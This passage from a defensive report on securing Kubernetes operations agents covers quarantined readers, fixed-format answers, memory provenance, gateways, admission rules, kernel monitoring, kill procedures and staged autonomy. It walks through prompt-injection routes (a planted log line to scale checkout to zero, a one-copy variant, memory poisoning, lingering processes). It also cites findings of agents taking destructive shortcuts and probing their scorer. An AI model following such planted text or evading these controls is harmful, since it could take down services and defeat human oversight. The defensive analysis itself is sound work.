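Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. The attacks came from the benchmark, so an attacker who targeted the boundary might succeed more often. The results also don't apply directly to the reader and planner pods, because those have no interpreter, and Podala Narasimha doesn't report any tests of them.

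A cluster could copy the idea by having the gateway store the reader's summary and give the planner only a variable name. The planner could then attach the summary to a ticket but couldn't use it to choose a repair.

### What fixed-format answers restore

If the planner needs to act on what the reader found, the reader can choose its answer from fixed lists. Willison allowed this exception in the original two-model pattern, provided that software checks the answer before the privileged model sees it. The shop's reader might return:

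```json
{
  "service": "checkout",
  "fault": "database_timeout",
  "needs_person": false
}
```

A program outside the reader's pod should reject unlisted values and extra fields in the reader's output, because a hijacked reader could skip a check inside its own pod. Using JSON isn't enough, since even one free-text field, such as "notes", would let the attacker's instructions through.

With 12 services and 8 kinds of fault, the reader can give only 192 different answers:

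12 × 8 × 2 = 192

log₂ 192 ≈ 7.6 bits

An attacker cannot use any combination of these values to instruct the planner to scale checkout to zero, but can still report a false fault, which may lead the planner to restart a healthy service. Asking the reader more questions gives the attacker more chances to influence the planner, so the gateway's limits on repeated changes are still useful.

| | CaMeL | Pods with free text | Pods with fixed answers |
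|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner sees | The user's request and tool descriptions | The request and the reader's text | The request and listed values |
| Can untrusted text introduce a new instruction? | No | Yes | No, if the check works |
| Does the system track where arguments came from? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the planner change course during the task? | Only along branches it wrote in advance | Yes | Yes, based on the listed values |

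For an operations agent, fixed answers seem a better compromise than free text or a complete program written in advance, though they work less well for unfamiliar faults. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a quarantined reader loses nuance, and a list of eight faults would leave out a lot of what Kale's agent finds. In those cases, the reader could return "other" and an engineer could read the full text.

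The evidence for fixed answers is mostly theoretical. Costa and colleagues included them in FIDES's design but left enforced output formats out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also notes that the FIDES evaluation didn't use the design's exception for yes-or-no answers and choices from a list.

### Memory as a delayed route

An agent with long-term memory can carry an attacker's text past all of these boundaries. Suppose that in August an attacker writes in a log that scaling checkout to zero resolved an earlier incident, and the agent saves this as a lesson. In October, a new alert starts a session, and the harness adds the saved lesson to the planner's context. The planner then reads the attacker's advice, even though the new logs are harmless and the old ones may no longer exist.

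The same can happen in CaMeL or FIDES if the memory store doesn't keep their labels. A value labeled untrusted in August would have no label in October, and the system might treat it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that, for the same reason, agents shouldn't carry earlier conversations into later requests without extra precautions. They tested only agents that start each request afresh and left shared memory to future work.

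Podala Narasimha recommends recording the user, tool and session behind each memory entry, and how much the team trusts it. Text from an untrusted tool result shouldn't enter long-term memory until someone has reviewed it. The software that writes to memory has to record the source and trust level, because a hijacked model could describe the malicious log line as advice from Lee. When the agent bases a new entry on older ones, it should also keep their sources and the lowest of their trust levels.

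He also gives each tenant and each agent a separate memory, so one customer's text can't influence an agent working for another customer, and a poisoned reader can't write directly to the planner's memory. But separate memories don't protect the shop from an attacker's text in its own logs, because the agent is supposed to read those logs.

If a malicious entry gets in, the team can restore the memory to an earlier point. To choose that point, it needs to know when the entry appeared, and the SC Media article recommends logging every memory write as a security event. In this example, going back to August would also delete two months of useful lessons. With a record of each entry's source, the team could instead delete everything from the malicious session and anything that later sessions derived from it. Neither method reverses changes the agent has already made to the cluster, so the team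 also has to check which sessions loaded the entry and what the agent did in them.

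## How the layers work together and how they are tested

Each control described so far has gaps, so a team has to combine several and rely on one to stop what another misses. Combining them helps much less if the same mistake can disable them all.

### The log-line attack against the full design

Podala Narasimha traces the log-line attack through his reference architecture, which combines the controls he proposes. Once the sentence about scaling checkout to zero is in the logs, the attack has to get past these points:

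1. The reader fetches the log line and sends the planner a summary as quoted data. The planner may ignore the instruction.
2. If the planner proposes the change anyway, its call has to go through the tool gateway, because its pod has no route to the API server. The gateway's policy denies any request for zero copies.
3. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the Kubernetes tool server sends the request to the API server, where the admission rule should reject it.
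4. The denied calls raise an alert, and an engineer can look for the cause.

He concludes that the attack has to defeat three independent enforcement points, but this seems to overstate the protection. The reader makes the planner less likely to propose the change, but it doesn't stop a planner that follows quoted text. The admission rule, as printed, doesn't cover the tool server that sends this request. Until the team corrects that rule, the gateway is the only point that reliably blocks the request. A role that doesn't let the tool server scale checkout at all would add a second reliable block.

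An attacker who asks for one copy instead of zero gets past both rules. The gateway then holds the call for an engineer to review because it changes production, and only that engineer can still stop it.

One independent researcher designed the architecture. The paper reports no measured attack success rates, delays or costs, and no red-team exercise against the design.

### A legitimate restart through the same points

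The controls also slow down useful work. In Podala Narasimha's second example, an alert reports that checkout is producing more errors than usual:

1. The alert starts the planner. No user has asked for anything, so the task carries the identity of the alerting service.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarise recent logs and metrics. The gateway allows these reads immediately.
3. The planner proposes restarting the deployment. The gateway holds the call because restarts in production need approval.
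4. The on-call engineer reviews the exact call and approves it.
5. The gateway exchanges the token and forwards the call. The tool server sends the request to the API server, which checks the role and the admission rule before applying the change.
6. A single trace connects the alert, the tool calls and the entry in the audit log.

He gives no times, so suppose the investigation takes 90 seconds, like the simple ones Kale's team runs, and makes eight tool calls. At 40 milliseconds per check, as in the tests of Omega, the gateway adds about 0.3 seconds. If the engineer takes five minutes to notice, read and approve the request, the restart happens about six and a half minutes after the alert, and about three quarters of that time is spent waiting for the engineer.

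The wait for approval can also interfere with other limits. If an agent has already used 10 of the 15 minutes that InfoQ's example Job allows, the engineer has only five left to approve the restart. If the approval comes later, the gateway might still forward the call, but the agent would no longer be running to check whether the restart helped. The approval should therefore expire no later than the Job.

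A team can test the approval step without needing an engineer to answer each request. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) built a simulated approver with an adjustable delay and refusal rate to test whether an agent tries something different after a refusal or repeats the same request.

### Three checks and one shared fault

Suppose three checks each miss 5% of attacks, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. An attack gets past all three with this probability:

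0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01%

Now add a 1% chance of a fault that disables all three at once:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

In this made-up example, out of 10,000 attacks, about one would succeed in the first case and about 100 in the second. Extra effort would help more if it went into the shared fault, which accounts for nearly all of the successful attacks in the second case. If the team instead improved each check so that it missed only 1% of attacks, about 1% of attacks would still succeed overall.

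A shared policy repository could cause such a fault. Podala Narasimha suggests keeping policies that apply on every cloud in one repository so that the rules stay consistent. But one bad change could then weaken both the gateway policy and the admission rule on every cluster. Kale's team also keeps its agent's permissions in Git. Argo CD, which keeps a cluster in line with a Git repository, can undo a permission that an administrator widened by hand and forgot about, but it would apply a bad change from the repository just as reliably.

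The team can keep the single repository and still prevent the gateway and the admission rules from failing together. Different people could approve changes to each, and the second change could wait until the first has passed its tests. The agent also opens pull requests, so it must not be able to open them against the policy repository.

The two rules against scaling to zero share a weakness even without a bad change, because both are based on the same idea of what a harmful request looks like.

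### Actions that aren't tool calls

Several layers can also miss the same actions because none is positioned to detect them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) ran 15 fixed actions through an agent harness and compared each control's records with those from the Linux kernel. It used no model, so every run repeated the same actions.

In one setup, the harness had its own permission checks and a gateway stood in front of the tool servers. These controls checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and connecting directly to the network. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Used together, the two setups would have missed only one action, a message sent over UDP.

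Toyoda and colleagues also analysed 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. Five of them bypass every kind of control above the kernel, so adding gateways or harness checks doesn't close them. One of the five is a process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. The experiments covered only four of the 15 routes. An action counts as "checked" if a control evaluated it, whether or not the control made the right decision.

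Podala Narasimha's design mostly handles such actions by limiting their effects. A script in the sandbox can start any program in its image, but it has no token and no network connection. In the guardscope tests, blocking outside traffic stopped both direct network connections, although neither went through the gateway.

### Watching system calls and audit logs

Podala Narasimha expects that someone will eventually misconfigure or get past the preventive layers, so he adds detection at two levels.

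The first is the kernel. eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel that run when, for example, a process opens a file or a network connection. Tetragon, a security tool that uses eBPF, can also stop the process. In his example, Tetragon kills any process in a sandbox that tries to open a file in the directories where Kubernetes and Amazon put tokens. The sandbox shouldn't contain a token, so a legitimate script has no reason to look there.

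This rule may not work with the sandbox's own isolation. Under gVisor or Kata, the script's request to open a file doesn't go directly to the host's kernel, so a program running in that kernel may never see it. Podala Narasimha counts both Tetragon and the second kernel as defences against the same malicious script, but he doesn't report testing them together. A team can test this by putting a harmless file at the token path and trying to open it from a sandbox.

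Kernel updates can also stop a control from working. ActPlane's programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a team that relies on a kernel control should test it after every node update.

The second level is the API server's audit log. Podala Narasimha would record which actions each agent normally takes and in which namespaces, then raise an alert when an agent does something new or its rate of calls changes. Kale found no normal baseline for an agent's investigations, but the API requests that result from them should be more predictable. A tool server that has only restarted deployments should trigger an alert if it starts editing roles. The alerts have to cover the tool servers' identities, because the tool servers send the requests.

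Denied calls are another signal. Podala Narasimha looks for a sudden rise in them, but an attempt to scale checkout to zero produces only one. No legitimate task in production should need that call, so the team could raise an alert whenever it is attempted.

A kernel rule can stop a process before it reads a file, but an audit log records a change after the API server has processed it. In the undefended attack, Kubernetes would begin shutting down the checkout pods before an engineer could read the alert.

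### Traces that never arrived

Detection also fails if the records don't reach the people or programs that need them. In Red Hat's trial of Kagenti, two simple faults silently discarded traces. The agents sent traces over HTTP to port 4318, but the collector was listening for a different protocol, gRPC, on port 4317. A filter in the collector also discarded trace entries that lacked the expected labels.

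An alert based on those traces would not have fired even if the agents had misbehaved, so the team has to test the whole path from an action to an alert. Before each run, the guardscope test program sends one action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the collected records. The shop could do the same every few minutes with a request to scale a test service to zero, and call an engineer if no record of the refusal arrives.

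That engineer's alert must not depend on the same collector. A separate program could check for the expected record and, if the record is missing, alert the engineer through another service.

### Limits on loops and repeated repairs

Incident reports give some support to Podala Narasimha's concern about runaway loops, which need no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving agents. In 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, nobody had attacked the agent, which did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as tests that used the live site's database. Public reports don't show how common each kind of incident is, and the 62 incidents cover accidents of all kinds, not just loops.

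The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents in offline environments, each with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the matched versions. The models caused no harm when a defence asked the user to confirm actions. This supports holding risky calls for approval, though a tired engineer may review them less carefully.

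Limits can stop a loop without anyone judging each action:

- **Reasoning cycles:** according to InfoQ, Kale's team stops a simple investigation after eight cycles of forming and testing a hypothesis. The limit can be lower, at twice the number of cycles within which 95% of successful investigations finish. For investigations across several domains, the ceiling is 15. The agent then hands its evidence to a person.
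- **Budgets and denials:** besides limiting changes, Podala Narasimha limits tool calls, model tokens and spending. A circuit breaker also stops the agent after repeated failed repairs of the same object or repeated denials.
- **Automatic reversal:** Odmark and colleagues save the affected object's state before a change, watch the service's performance for the next few seconds, and undo the change if performance gets worse. After two reversals, a third attempt has to wait for a person.
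- **Changes in progress:** *ARBITER* (2026), a system for automated repairs on Kubernetes, checks how many repair plans are running before it allows another. For two kinds of change, it restores the previous state if pods stop being ready.

The system might miss the checkout outage if it checks only for unready pods, but it would detect the outage if it measured completed payments.

The threshold for Kale's cycle limit also comes from successful runs. If difficult investigations keep hitting the limit, they won't count as successes, and the threshold may become too low for them. A team should look at the investigations it cut off as well as those that finished.

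An attacker who can make the agent attempt forbidden calls could trip the circuit breaker and disable the agent during an outage. Stopping the agent is still safer than letting it continue, provided engineers can handle the incident without it.

### What a stop procedure must revoke

Sometimes the team has to stop the agent completely. Podala Narasimha wants one rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity and cloud access, scales the agent to zero, blocks its network traffic and ends its sessions at the gateway. He argues that revoking its identity and gateway access is enough to stop the agent, even if the pod keeps running, because it has no other way to act.

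That is true of new tool calls, but some of the agent's earlier work can continue. The table is an inference from the designs described so far.

| What to stop or revoke | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Alerts and requests that start the agent | The next alert starts a new agent |
| Gateway sessions and calls waiting for approval | An engineer approves a held call, and the gateway sends it |
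| The agent's pods and service account tokens | A stolen copy of a token may still work |
| Exchanged tokens and temporary cloud keys | They may work until they expire, even after the original credential is gone |
| Sandboxes the agent has claimed | A script keeps running after the agent stops |
| Open pull requests | Someone merges a change that the hijacked agent proposed |
| Memory entries from the affected sessions | A restarted agent reads the attacker's text again |

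Scaling to zero also doesn't work for agents that run as Jobs, like those of Kale's team. The team would have to delete the running Jobs and stop the back end from creating more.

Ending the gateway sessions should come first because it blocks every tool at once. But the team also needs a way to stop the tool servers directly, in case the gateway itself has failed. The engineers should hold the credentials for the stop procedure, and the agent should not be able to access them.

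A rehearsal can measure how well this works. A script uses a test agent's identity to make a harmless tool call every second while an engineer runs the procedure. The time of the last successful call shows how long a hijacked agent could have continued. Afterwards, the script should try old copies of the agent's tokens.

### Testing one boundary at a time

If the gateway blocks a test attack, the admission rule behind it goes untested. Podala Narasimha therefore proposes disabling the layers above each enforcement point and checking that the point prevents the harm on its own. He leaves the experiments to future work, but a team could run a version of them on a test cluster that uses the same policies as production.

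A script should replace the model. A model might refuse the attacker's request, and the test would then pass without ever reaching the boundary.

| Boundary | What to disable or bypass | What to try | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway policy | The model | Send a tool call for zero copies | The gateway denies the call |
| Admission rule | The gateway policy | Send the same request through the tool server | The API server rejects it |
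| Role | The gateway policy | Change a service that the role doesn't list | The API server denies it before admission |
| Network policy | Credential limits, by putting a valid token in the agent's pod | Call the API server directly | The connection fails |

The second test would expose the gap in Podala Narasimha's printed rule, because the test service would go down to zero copies.

Each test also needs a harmless request that should succeed, such as scaling the service to five copies. Otherwise a broken tool server that rejects everything would seem to enforce the boundary perfectly. Wang and colleagues similarly use matched versions that differ from the incident in only one respect.

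Removing a layer can also show that it contributes less than expected. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults on a live Kubernetes cluster and consults runbooks, which are written repair instructions. The researchers planted a runbook with an instruction to delete the namespace. A filter rejected it in all 80 analyses where the filter was on. With the filter off, the model read the runbook in all 20 analyses but never recommended the deletion, so the filter had prevented no harmful recommendations in this test. They still keep the filter because it adds almost no overhead and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

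### Published attack tests on Kubernetes agents

When a test finds no failures, its size determines how reassuring the result is. If *n* independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as this, with 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For Patel and colleagues' 20 analyses, the bound is about 14%. The real uncertainty is larger because they used one malicious instruction, one model and only four kinds of fault, and they set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Their system also only gives advice and can't carry out repairs.

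Even so, this is one of the few such tests on a live cluster. Patel and colleagues discuss several live benchmarks for operations agents, including *SREGym* (2026), and know of none that tampers with the documents an agent consults. Podala Narasimha proposes a Kubernetes version of AgentDojo, with malicious text in logs, events, annotations, tickets and tool descriptions. The benchmark would measure attack success and completed tasks with no controls, with each layer alone, and with all layers together. It was still a proposal in October 2026, and no benchmark of this kind seems to have been published.

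Other studies cover parts of the problem:

- In the planted-telemetry experiment that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without reducing normal performance.
- *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) replaces ordinary logs with structured records of changes and keeps untrusted text separate. None of 50 attacks succeeded against each configuration, which gives an upper bound of about 6%.
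- For Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0% in the AWS log attacks, which rests on 160 trials, Shah gives an upper bound of 2.3%.
- *InfraBench* (2026) tests infrastructure agents on 12 tasks. An audit flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or about 0.16%, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the program that scored the agents.

The bounds for the log and telemetry attacks apply only to attacks like those tested. None of these results shows how well a Kubernetes agent would withstand adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

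### From shadow mode to autonomous operation

A team also has to decide when an agent may act without approval. InfoQ describes four phases that Kale's team uses to expand its agent's permissions:

| Phase | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | Read production data and make diagnoses, which people later compare with known outcomes |
| 2. Read-only assist | Show its diagnosis and evidence to the on-call engineer |
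| 3. Limited remediation | Make low-risk repairs, such as restarting a pod, after an operator approves |
| 4. Autonomous operation | Resolve routine incidents alone, and pass on cases where its confidence is low or the repair is outside its scope |

The agent's code stays the same in every phase. Each phase has its own service account, roles, Vault policy and network policy, so promoting the agent means changing configuration in a reviewed pull request. With three environments, this gives 12 sets of permissions to maintain. Kale's team added the phases to an existing system and now says it should have built them in from the start.

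The agent moves up only when it meets these criteria:

| Promotion | Minimum sample | Success | Safety | Human trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 incidents across at least three domains | Over 95% correct diagnoses | No attempts at unsafe actions | – |
| 2 to 3 | 150 assisted incidents | Operators agree with over 90% of diagnoses | No recommendations outside its scope | Operators accept over 80% with minimal edits |
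| 3 to 4 | 100 approved repairs | Over 99% completed successfully | Under 1% rolled back | Over 95% correct escalations, plus sign-off from the operations lead and platform owner |

The agent moves back a phase if its diagnostic accuracy over the last 30 days falls below 92%, if the team has to roll back more than 2% of its repairs, or if it acts outside its permitted scope. It can return to the later phase only after a review.

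Kale says each team should choose its own numbers. He doesn't report how long his agent took to pass each stage, or whether it has ever moved back.

### What 100 clean repairs show

The sample sizes are small for the claims they support. An agent that makes exactly 100 repairs can keep its rollback rate under 1% only by having no rollbacks. Even then, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%, which is above the 2% rate that would send the agent back a phase. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 repairs with no rollbacks, or about 470 with one.

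The next table shows how often agents with different true failure rates would complete 100 or 300 repairs without a failure.

| True failure rate | 100 clean repairs | 300 clean repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% |

If the test requires 100 repairs without a failure, an agent that fails 2% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. It will probably pass eventually if the team keeps checking the latest 100 repairs. If the test requires 300, almost no such agent would pass, but an agent that fails 0.5% of the time would also fail the test more than three times out of four. To promote good agents reliably, a team needs a larger sample and has to allow a few failures.

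An agent can also pass the first promotion with 96 correct diagnoses out of 100, but its true accuracy could be as low as about 91%, which is below the threshold for moving it back. If the incidents come equally from three domains, each domain contributes only about 33. If nearly all the repairs are pod restarts, they show little about how safely the agent can clear a cache.

A busy team might collect 300 repairs within weeks, but a small team that sees two a week would need almost three years. The model would probably have changed by then, and the team would have to collect new evidence, so it may reasonably leave the agent in phase 3. Odmark and colleagues found that small samples had exaggerated some effects in their own experiments about threefold, which is another reason not to rely on early results.

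The repairs in phase 3 are also a selected group, because an operator has approved each one. A harmful proposal that the operator rejects never counts as a failed repair, so the success rate measures the agent and the operator together. In phase 4, the agent works alone. The team should therefore count rejected proposals too and work out what would have happened if the agent had carried them out.

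None of the criteria tests how the agent responds to an attack. An agent could complete 300 ordinary repairs and still follow the first malicious log line it reads, and an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works. Shadow mode is a good time to test this, because the agent can't change anything. The team could plant instructions in some of the logs and count how often the agent proposes the action they call for.
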